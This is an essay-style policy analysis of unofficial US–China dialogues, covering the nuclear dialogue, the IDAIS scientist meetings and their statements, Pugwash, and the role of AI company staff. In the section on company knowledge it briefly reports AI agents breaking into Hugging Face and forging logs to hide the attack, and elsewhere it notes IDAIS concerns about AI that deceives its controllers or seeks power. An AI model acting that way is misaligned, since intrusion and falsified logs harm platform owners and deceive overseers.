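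Experts outside government usually have less access, but they can sometimes start dialogues that officials later support. In 2002 Bates Gill, then at CSIS, held an informal roundtable on nuclear issues in Beijing. He and other participants then lobbied in Washington for a regular dialogue, and the Bush administration agreed to pay for one. Roberts, who tells this story, had also argued for such a dialogue. The administration had its own reason to agree, since Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted each military to "demystify" itself to the other.

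Independent experts can continue meeting when officials cannot. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed a chapter to *Taking Stock*, describes a series of meetings between Chinese scientists and a committee of the US National Academies that began in 1988 and was still running in 2020. Exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories lasted only from 1996 to 1998, when a congressional report alleged that China had stolen American technology. The two militaries held one official nuclear discussion, in 2008. The process lapsed after China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to China-US Focus.

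A dialogue can last for decades without much influence. Santoro (2022) points out in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that American and Russian nuclear experts knew one another well, but that this did nothing to limit the collapse of relations between their governments.

### China's semi-official experts

Many Chinese participants do not fit any of the three groups. They work for institutes attached to a ministry, the armed forces or the Communist Party, or they hold university posts and also advise the government. They are not officials, but they depend on official bodies in a way that a professor at Stanford does not.

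The nuclear dialogue had two Chinese partners of this kind. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is affiliated with the Foreign Ministry, and its chairman in 2020 was a former ambassador. The China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) reports that military officers who had retired or were on leave founded it, and that it actively looks for foreign "counterparts" for conferences. The Chinese participants in Roberts's 2020 review workshop also included researchers from the Central Party School and from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons.

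Semi-official experts can discuss policy with some precision, as their published work on AI shows. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) reports views from around the time of the Beijing summit. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and proposed that the two countries agree on red lines instead. His colleague Xiao Qian also thought a sweeping agreement on AI was unrealistic and suggested joint or parallel exercises on accidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone. These statements are more detailed than the official ones but do not contradict them.

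Former officials can also move into this middle category. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Yao retired from the PLA in 2016 and became an adviser to a military science association and a member of an academic committee at the Tsinghua centre. China has no changes of ruling party that remove a whole generation of senior officials at once, so someone like Fu may keep her access longer than an American who held a similar post. She could still lose it if she fell out of favour.

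Experts close to a government may still have little influence on it. By Roberts's account, Chinese nuclear experts seemed to agree unanimously that Beijing should accept official nuclear talks, but the Party rejected their advice. One of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". Yet in September 2020 a senior Chinese participant said that Beijing's think tanks had been assigned to recommend topics for dialogue. The same experts may have little influence for years and then be useful when the leadership wants ideas.

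The United States has a smaller group of such people. Roberts's laboratory depends on the Department of Energy, and other regular American participants taught at military institutions, the Naval Postgraduate School or National Defense University. A convenor who lists such people as "academic" will mislead others about both sides. It is more useful to find out who pays each person, who receives their reports and whether they have ever disagreed with a superior in front of foreigners.

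### The US–China strategic nuclear dialogue

The United States sponsored the nuclear dialogue because it knew little about Chinese nuclear thinking and its officials had almost no contact with their counterparts on the subject. The State and Defense departments supported it, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for nearly all of it. CSIS ran the first rounds, and the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran later ones with the Naval Postgraduate School. Roberts counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, which cost the agency about $5 million over 15 years.

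The first meeting, in April 2004, had 29 participants. From 2009 the Beijing meetings were much larger, with more than 80 people, and more senior. Yao's chapter gives the fullest description of who came.

| | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Serving military | Joint Staff | General Staff, armaments department, nuclear missile force, military academies |
| Civilian officials | Departments of Defense, State and Energy | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Commerce |
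| Retired officials | Four-star commanders of the forces responsible for nuclear weapons and the Pacific | Retired PLA officers |
| Other experts | Think tanks and universities | Nuclear weapons scientists, nuclear industry, think tanks and universities |

Chinese officers took years to take an active part. Nobody from the PLA's nuclear missile force, then called the Second Artillery, attended the first few rounds. In the late 2000s its representatives began to sit against the back wall, where they rarely spoke. Later they took seats at the table, first retired officers and then those on active duty, and gave papers. Santoro and Gromoll thought some of these papers offered valuable insight into the force's strategy and operations.

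The rest of the Chinese delegation also opened up. In the early rounds its members brought prepared talking points, especially on Taiwan, but from the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans learned that China's leaders had reviewed whether to keep the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. People spoke more freely in tabletop exercises and small groups than in full sessions.

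The officers' frankness had limits. Chinese participants would not discuss the size of their nuclear forces, and at some meetings they learned more than they shared, though most of what the Americans told them was already public. Santoro and Gromoll still judged the exchange worthwhile for the United States because information about Chinese nuclear policy was rare. They are not neutral, since both attended many rounds, Santoro helped organise them, and the agency that funded the dialogue also funded their review.

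Candid remarks can also become out of date. In 2008, Chinese experts told the Americans that Party leaders had chosen to improve the quality of their nuclear forces before considering any large increase in numbers. Chinese participants later said that Washington had no reason to fear a sprint to nuclear parity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, after the dialogue had stopped, evidence emerged of a rapid nuclear build-up, including more than 100 new missile silos. This does not prove that the participants lied, because they may have described the policy accurately before the leaders changed it, or the leaders may not have told them. Even a serving officer may not know what the head of state will want in five years.

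The two sides describe the end of the dialogue differently. From the start, American officials had wanted it to lead to official talks, and from about 2013 they warned that they might stop supporting it if it did not. Chinese participants answered that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. China then failed to host the Beijing meetings due in 2018 and 2019, and the Chinese delegations to Hawaii became less senior. No officer from the missile force came to the 2019 meeting there. The American side gave China until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing round and, when it did not, ended the dialogue.

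Yao attributes the decline mainly to the worsening relationship under Trump. She writes that the Chinese postponed the 2018 meeting because the United States had sanctioned a PLA department and its head. American visas became harder to get, and several Chinese participants were harassed at US airports, which made them less willing to travel. Roberts adds that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency wanted to spend its money on dialogues with allies and partners, and he thinks Washington felt it had to carry out its threat. These explanations are compatible, but Yao's account of visas and airports suggests that American policy caused some of the fall in seniority that the Americans counted against China.

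The dialogue failed in its main aim. Although it had more senior people, more meetings and more money than most unofficial dialogues, it could not bring about official talks that China's leaders did not want. American policy hardly changed either, and Roberts admits that Washington did not adjust it in response to what it had learned.

### Testing two claims of influence

In Sarah Beran's account of the military talks, quoted by KPBS, "we" floated the ideas in Track II. She probably meant the government in which she was serving, so officials may have come up with the ideas and used the unofficial meetings to find out how the other side would react. If so, the participants were useful mainly because both governments trusted them as messengers.

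Other evidence supports the general practice. Roberts, who served in a different administration, lists "floating a few trial balloons" among the achievements of the nuclear dialogue, and Shanahan's group met the Pentagon before and after its own meetings. But neither of them mentions the 2023 talks. KPBS's account of those talks relies on Beran alone and quotes nobody from the Chinese side. Beran was also about to take a post at the National Committee, which gave her a reason to think well of Track II.

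The governments might have restored the talks even without the unofficial meetings. Biden and Xi were preparing for a summit and needed something to announce, and military contacts between the two countries have often stopped and started. The American and Chinese defence ministers met for 75 minutes in Singapore on 31 May 2024 (Sun 2024), which shows that the agreement took effect but not what caused it. The unofficial meetings probably helped officials choose the level and topics of the talks, but it is much less certain that they were the reason the talks resumed.

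Shanahan's claim that the 2024 nuclear statement was "only possible" because of Track II is bolder. The closest support comes from the anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting, who told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been one of the seven outcomes of the 2023 summit without Track II dialogues, because officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is a plausible way for unofficial talks to help, but it is weak corroboration because it concerns a different summit and the speaker belonged to the same group as Shanahan.

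The nuclear statement has at least three other explanations. One is that the American government already held this position and wanted China to adopt it. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* reports that the United States had long maintained that AI should not replace human judgement in such decisions. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said before the 2023 summit that the White House was interested in engaging China on limiting AI in nuclear command.

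The subject was also unusually easy to agree on. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staff member, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit" and that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep nuclear weapons out of AI's hands. The nuclear dialogue supports his view. Fifteen years of unofficial talks did not lead China to accept official discussions of its nuclear forces, which would have reduced its secrecy, but the 2024 statement required no inspections or disclosures.

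The official channel may also deserve the credit. *China-US launch AI dialogue* attributes the statement to the intergovernmental talks in Geneva. That explanation is also open to doubt, because Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former White House official, calls those talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Officials may have made progress after the meeting, or neither kind of talk may have mattered much.

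American motives don't explain why China agreed. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) points out that China had never made such a statement before. Track II could have mattered here if Chinese experts had used the discussions to persuade their own government that the commitment was safe. A Chinese official or adviser's account of doing so would be much stronger evidence than another American participant's memory. For now, it is reasonable to believe that unofficial talks made the statement easier, but the evidence doesn't show that it was "only possible" because of them.

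Chinese participants make similar claims about earlier agreements. The Tsinghua nuclear expert Li Bin (2011) says that strategic nuclear exchanges proved important during the test-ban negotiations of 1994–96. He counts official negotiations and unofficial meetings together, so his examples cannot show what the unofficial meetings added.

### Whether to have serving officials in the room

Serving officials who attend hear the discussion firsthand. American officials became regular, active participants in the nuclear dialogue and could question Chinese experts directly. Convenors who leave officials out can get much of this benefit by briefing them before and after each meeting, as Shanahan's group did. But a briefing contains only what the messenger thought worth repeating, and officials who receive one can't ask the foreign participants follow-up questions.

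Serving officials also know how their own systems work. A commentary in Small Wars Journal argues that states cannot signal clearly how they may use military AI unless the people who run the policy and use the systems take part. The commentary is about official talks, and its argument applies only partly to unofficial ones. Officials in unofficial talks speak personally so that nothing they say counts as an authoritative assurance. But their practical knowledge is still useful, especially for AI, where what a retired officer knew three years ago may no longer be true.

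One objection to including officials is that they make other participants more guarded, as Kraft's autonomy dilemma predicts. This effect can weaken over time. In the nuclear dialogue, Chinese delegates came to disagree openly in front of their own officers. That took several years of meetings with many of the same people, so a convenor with money for only two rounds should not expect it.

Another objection comes from Beijing's claim that the nuclear dialogue made official talks unnecessary. A Track 1.5 meeting with senior officials can give a government many of the benefits of official talks without the obligations. But China had let earlier agreements on official nuclear talks lapse, in 1997 and 2006 among other occasions, so leaving officials out might only have ended the contact. Santoro argues that both sides should say at the start that official talks are the goal. The two governments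 now have official talks on AI, and the danger is smaller as long as those continue.

A dialogue that relies on officials is also vulnerable when relations between governments worsen. The American sponsor of the nuclear dialogue valued it partly for the seniority of the Chinese delegation, and funding fell when that seniority declined. Academics from both countries met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, after the official sponsors had lost patience.

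Some people object that officials come to collect intelligence. The anonymous former official in Thailand assumed that every meeting included someone with that job. He did not mind, because he wanted the Chinese government to receive the information, and a written report would get it there faster. His argument works for messages about policy or accident rules, but not for technical specifics, which need protection whether or not officials attend.

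Organisers can also divide the work between meetings. Lewis Dunn, a former US ambassador who contributed to Roberts's review, suggests that unofficial groups explore options first and pass the results to official talks, which can then give assurances an "official stamp". In the nuclear dialogue, the Beijing meetings were large and had more senior officials, while the Hawaii meetings had a higher proportion of academics and spent more time on concepts and scenarios. Many people attended both, and Roberts thought the dialogue worked best when it alternated between the two.

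## Eminent scientists as anchors

Convenors of AI dialogues use eminent scientists such as Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton as anchors, participants whose presence persuades others to attend and gives the dialogue public weight. Unlike officials, who get their influence from current or former posts, Yao and Hinton get theirs from science. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize.

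### What an anchor does

Anchors help attract other participants. Four of them convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023: Yao of Tsinghua; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the American research non-profit FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts conferences.

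Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop the meeting, did not have comparable reputations. They went on to found the Safe AI Forum, which was a project of FAR.AI until the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. A scientist in Beijing who saw Yao's name on the meeting did not have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar foreign non-profit.

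Anchors can also protect less senior participants. A doctoral student at ETH Zurich signed the first IDAIS statement alongside Yao and Bengio. A young Chinese researcher who warned publicly, and alone, that AI might escape human control could look alarmist to an employer. The same warning is safer to sign when a scientist whom Xi Jinping has publicly praised has signed it too. However, a student may hesitate to contradict a Turing Award winner, and a statement that everyone signs does not show any doubts the signers had. Organisers who want to hear those doubts could hold some sessions without the anchors.

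Famous names also attract press attention. Futurism, an American technology site, introduced the statement from the third IDAIS meeting by noting that Hinton had signed it with the former president of Baidu. Such publicity suits a series that publishes its conclusions and signatories' names, but it would harm a dialogue whose participants needed their attendance to stay private.

A national leader may receive a Nobel laureate when a policy analyst with the same message would get no reply. A photograph with a famous scientist is also good publicity for the leader, so a meeting is weak evidence that the leader took any advice.

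### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS has met five times. Its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

| Meeting | Place and date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | The need for coordinated global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross |
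| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance and verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI systems that deceive the people who control them |
| London | April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about 20 signatories in 2023 and just over 30 in 2025. Computer scientists have always led the group, but people from other fields have always taken part. The first meeting included a former head of the British government's AI office and an official of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government on AI policy, joined in Beijing. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a serving official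 from Singapore's technology regulator signed in Venice. A few executives, including the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, have also signed.

The order of events at these meetings partly avoids Kraft's autonomy dilemma, because officials are not present while the scientists draft their statement. In Beijing the scientists discussed AI risks and agreed a statement on the first day, and met senior Chinese officials and company heads only on the second. The organisers used a similar order in Venice and Shanghai. Chinese signatories still knew that people from their own government would read the text the next day, so they cannot have felt entirely free.

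The early statements moved from general principles towards specific demands. In Oxford the participants called AI safety "a global public good" and asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Beijing group wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. To enforce such red lines, the Venice group suggested that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross them, and that countries could refuse market access to those that did not comply, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

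IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. That is the organisers' description of a private conversation, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

The series also has much better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. Two of its five meetings took place in China, two in England and one in Italy. IDAIS says the scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai talks, and policymakers in Venice, but it mentions no equivalent meeting with senior American officials. A convenor who wanted to influence both governments would need to add a round in Washington or recruit Americans who could brief officials there.

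### The London statement

Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and all four founders attended. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives the main warning that within a year, non-state actors with very little technical capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed.

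The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), covers cyberattacks and biology separately. On cyberattacks, the signatories argue that AI systems can already do work in hours that takes expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They think some damage is now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from threatening society as a whole. They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly. As of mid-2025, AI systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, and the signatories fear that later systems will help far more people attempt mass-casualty attacks.

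Among other things, they recommend tests before release, identity checks for users of the most dangerous capabilities, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. They want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release, and to write those thresholds into a "legal compact" because they do not trust voluntary promises alone.

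These demands are better evidence of the participants' candour than the warning about terrorists and criminals, whom both governments already oppose. The signatories think delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Several leading developers of these models are Chinese, so Yao and Zhang signed a proposal that could slow companies in their own country. American signatories asked for legal obligations when Washington relied heavily on voluntary arrangements.

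The protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced a month later overlaps closely with the London statement, but the scientists may not have influenced him, since officials could see the same advances in AI-assisted hacking for themselves. The statement was useful at least as evidence that prominent Chinese scientists shared the American concern.

### Access that scientists already had

The evidence that anchors can reach leaders looks strongest in China, but much of it concerns access that the scientists had independently of the dialogue. In June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, Xi wrote a public letter to Yao. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Xi was replying to a letter from Yao and praised Yao's scientific work. Yao had taught at Tsinghua since 2004 and had trained many of the people who founded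 China's AI companies. Xi's letter shows Yao's standing in Beijing, which is a good reason to invite him, but it is not evidence that IDAIS gave him that standing or that Xi agreed with him about AI risk.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. The official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues treat this as a sign that Chinese scientists concerned about catastrophic risk may be influencing the leadership. But the scientist who briefed the session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, whose name is not on the IDAIS signature lists for the first four meetings. His briefing shows that the Party listens to eminent scientists it chooses itself, but it is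 much weaker evidence that any dialogue has influence.

Hinton's visit to Shanghai in July 2025 is better evidence that the dialogue gives scientists access to officials. He works in Canada and had no position in the Chinese system that would have given him regular contact with them. After the technical sessions, he and the other scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to IDAIS, which does not name the officials. Hinton also spoke at the World AI Conference, a large event in Shanghai that the Chinese government helps to organise, so he might have met officials without IDAIS. The hosts probably mattered as well. Yao leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which was one of the Safe AI Forum's two local partners, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A foreign anchor can gain access through a Chinese one, and the dialogue brings the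 two together.

Zhang has made the broadest claim about the series. FAR.AI quotes him in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* as saying that many governments, "including China", have used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he helped found the series and names none of the policies. Someone who could name a regulation and the official who drafted it would be a much better source.

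A convenor can ask about any such meeting whether the scientist had met the leader before the dialogue began, who arranged the meeting, and whether the scientist presented something the dialogue had produced. On the last question, the Shanghai meeting is stronger evidence than Xi's letter, because the scientists handed over a statement they had written together that week.

### Scientists and the founding of CnAISDA

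The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the most important institution that IDAIS participants have helped create. It is a network of existing Chinese organisations that China presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer and colleagues studied it using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

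They identify four notable figures in building the network: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four had signed at least two IDAIS statements by the time the network began work in Paris in February 2025. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the Paris event.

All of them also had ties to the government before IDAIS existed, so IDAIS cannot take credit for those connections. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that declared in 2021 that AI must always remain under human control, and Zeng sat on the same body. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and that university presidents are generally Party officials.

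They also had other contact with foreign ideas about AI risk. Some Chinese scientists signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting. In November 2023 Chinese representatives attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, raised the idea of a Chinese institute on a conference panel in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official body. Singer and colleagues credit the whole sequence of events, including IDAIS.

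The wording of the statements is a better clue to what IDAIS added. The Oxford group called AI safety a global public good in October 2023. Xue then led the drafting of a paper on that theme by several Chinese institutions. It appeared in July 2024, and the phrase became the headline of the Venice statement two months later. At the Paris event, the organisers of CnAISDA distributed a document proposing scientific consensus on red lines and early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. The Beijing group had discussed red lines, and the Venice group had discussed early-warning thresholds. "Public good" is an ordinary term in economics, and other experts were writing about red lines, so the match is suggestive at best. It does resemble what RAND observed in India, where policymakers made an outside proposal their own.

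CnAISDA also shows that good access can have limited results. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test AI models. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supported the network largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. They found little sign yet that the scientists, despite gaining an official platform for talking to foreigners, had changed how China regulates its own advanced models.

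These judgements come from people with some connection to the series. Guest, one of the study's three authors, wrote the organisers' guide of 2023 with Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. The study was published by the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had signed the Venice statement. The study is not flattering to IDAIS, but a convenor relying on it should know that the field is small and the same people often run the dialogues, write the advice and assess the results.

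### The Pugwash precedent

The Pugwash Conferences are an obvious forerunner of IDAIS. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. It asked scientists to meet and assess the danger together. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered them his house. Many more conferences followed.

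National groups chose most of the participants, who attended as individuals. The American group worked through the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society. The Soviet group was a committee of the state's Academy of Sciences, and its members needed official approval to travel. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led it for much of the 1960s, was a vice-president of the academy and chaired the parliament of the Russian republic. Scientists who openly disagreed with Soviet policy had little chance of joining the delegation, but its members could report to the leadership when they got home.

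The Americans sometimes gained access later. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, and Walt Rostow, an economist, attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960. Within weeks both were working in President Kennedy's White House, Wiesner as his science adviser.

Historians can trace fairly closely how one idea moved from scientists into negotiations. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested that sealed, automatic earthquake detectors could help verify a ban on nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy. The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal, so it did not require the detectors. The scientists had put a proposal into the negotiations within months, but they could not settle the dispute over inspections.

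The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), partly credits repeated contact between American and Soviet scientists for Moscow's decision to sign a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. At a 1964 conference in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. The idea that defence could be dangerous struck Soviet participants as odd, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it in 1967. By 1972, American officials were also putting the argument directly to Soviet leaders, and missile defences were expensive and did not work well. The scientists probably made the argument familiar in Moscow before the government had a reason to accept it.

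Pugwash also shows that a meeting and its participants can have very different standing. Guest and colleagues describe the damage from Eaton's funding, and in 1961 a Senate subcommittee's staff also produced a hostile analysis of the conferences. Yet in 1967 the Johnson administration, which had kept its distance from Pugwash, used people from its network to pass a message to North Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, worked through a French scientist who took part in Pugwash and the scientist's friend Raymond Aubrac. Aubrac could see Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, because Ho had stayed at his house in 1946. The contact failed to start negotiations, and its best asset, Aubrac's friendship with Ho, had not come from a conference.

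The Safe AI Forum refuses money from AI companies, which protects IDAIS against one modern version of the Eaton problem. An American critic could still point to the Chinese state-backed laboratory that helped host the Shanghai meeting, much as senators once pointed to the Soviet academy. Publishing a full account of who paid for each round would answer some of that criticism.

### Distance from current work

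Many Pugwash physicists had built nuclear weapons or still advised their governments on them. All four founders of IDAIS work at universities or research institutes, while companies develop the most capable AI systems and keep many of the details private. An eminent professor may therefore not know which weaknesses company engineers have recently found or fixed.

Other participants can supply the hands-on knowledge of current models that an eminent scientist may lack. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a scientist from the American company Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and the London signatories relied on recent experiments with current models. Anchors need enough knowledge to recognise which findings matter and enough standing to make officials listen. This fails if the famous participant briefs officials while the person who did the experiment stays at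 home. Convenors can prevent that by asking officials to meet both together.

### Age and scarcity

Yao turns 80 and Hinton 79 in December 2026. Long flights and three-day meetings will become harder for them, and a series that depends on their names may weaken suddenly. But at their age they no longer need to please an employer or win a grant to advance their careers, so they can speak frankly.

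Pugwash survived the loss of its most famous founders because it also had Joseph Rotblat. Rotblat, a physicist who had left the atomic bomb project, was the youngest signatory of Russell's manifesto and much less famous than Einstein. He helped run the conferences for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. A convenor should look for someone like him while the famous anchors are still active, and let that person become known to officials on both sides.

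There are also too few anchors for the number of dialogues. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The same scientists keep appearing. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue all sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which Zhang advises. Familiarity helps them to agree quickly. But an official who receives three documents with similar conclusions may take them for three independent judgements, when largely the same people produced all three.

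### Public positions

Scientists who warn loudly about AI can seem like campaigners. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Hinton and Bengio joined more than 1,000 people in calling for a ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. An American official who thinks such warnings are exaggerated may dismiss a dialogue that both men endorse. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

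Excluding everyone with strong opinions would be a mistake, since those opinions are often why busy scientists agree to attend. People who disagree publicly can still work together on a narrower question. In a 2025 newspaper article, Fu challenged Bengio's warnings about open-weight models, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Five months later, both signed the Shanghai statement on AI deception. The choice of subject also matters, because officials who would ignore a proposal to ban superintelligence may still read one about hackers attacking hospitals.

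If officials have come to know an anchor mainly as a campaigner, a second anchor with a different reputation can help, such as a scientist who builds AI systems and has never signed an open letter. The dialogue would then be harder to dismiss as a campaign, although drafting a joint statement might take longer.

### Knowledge of policy

Scientists may know what a safe system requires without knowing what a government will accept. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, finds that people in the AI safety community have very different expectations from former negotiators who have dealt with China. His example is a proposed deal under which both countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of advanced AI by 2029. He warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a disguised attempt to hold China back, and that it dislikes the transparency arms control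 depends on.

The London statement has some of this weakness. Its signatories want a legal compact between governments and developers but do not explain which courts would enforce it or how Washington could check that a Chinese company had complied. The scientists asked for more than either government was ready to negotiate. By November, Bessent was aiming only for the two governments to exchange best practices on testing.

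Part of the scientists' job is to propose ideas that governments will not yet accept. Negotiators start from what their governments will accept now, and Soviet officials in 1964 would have ruled out limits on missile defence. An unofficial dialogue can keep an idea available until conditions change. But the scientists should know which of their proposals are for immediate use and which may take a decade. IDAIS already includes people who could help them decide, such as Fu and Xue. IDAIS would gain more from them, and from a former American negotiator, if they marked up the draft before the scientists signed it.

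## Staff of frontier AI companies

The safety tests and release delays that the London signatories wanted depend on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Their employees have current technical knowledge that eminent professors often lack, but their employers have secrets to protect and money at stake.

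### What companies know that governments do not

The company that built an AI system may know much more about it than any official does. By contrast, governments owned the nuclear weapons discussed in the older dialogues, and they employed or paid most of the people who understood them. A retired commander could know roughly as much about his country's forces as his government did.

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and forged logs to try to hide the attack. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers described the attack publicly in late August. A former defence official at a dialogue that month could have added little about why the agents behaved as they did.

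Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House's recent accord with AI companies does not require it either. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British equivalent. Chinese regulators have more power over companies and recently demanded safety tests, but China has no specialised central body to judge the results.

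These gaps affect the incident channel that the two presidents announced in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. Until those exist, dialogue participants who want to know what has gone wrong inside a company may have to ask someone who works there.

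Convenors have more alternatives to company staff in China than in the United States. Guest and colleagues point to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a semi-governmental laboratory that was among China's leading developers in 2023, and say the United States arguably has no equivalent. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also runs tests for extreme risks. Leaving out company staff would therefore probably weaken an American delegation more than a Chinese one.

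### What employees can explain and what they cannot promise

Company staff can describe how developers test models in practice. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the United States and China compare ways of organising "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix weaknesses before release. People who have done this work know details that written policies omit, such as how long a test takes and what a team skips when a launch date approaches.

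Company staff can also judge which safeguards are practical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* came with a second report on managing the risks of AI agents, which drew on what developers already do. One of its ten principles, "least privilege", means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. According to the report, some principles are well established, while those for many agents working together still need research. Academics and diplomats could have written a similar list, but they would have struggled to say which principles companies can already follow.

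Company staff can also compare results. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the Shanghai laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to Anthropic's. An outsider could have made that comparison only after seeing Anthropic's findings.

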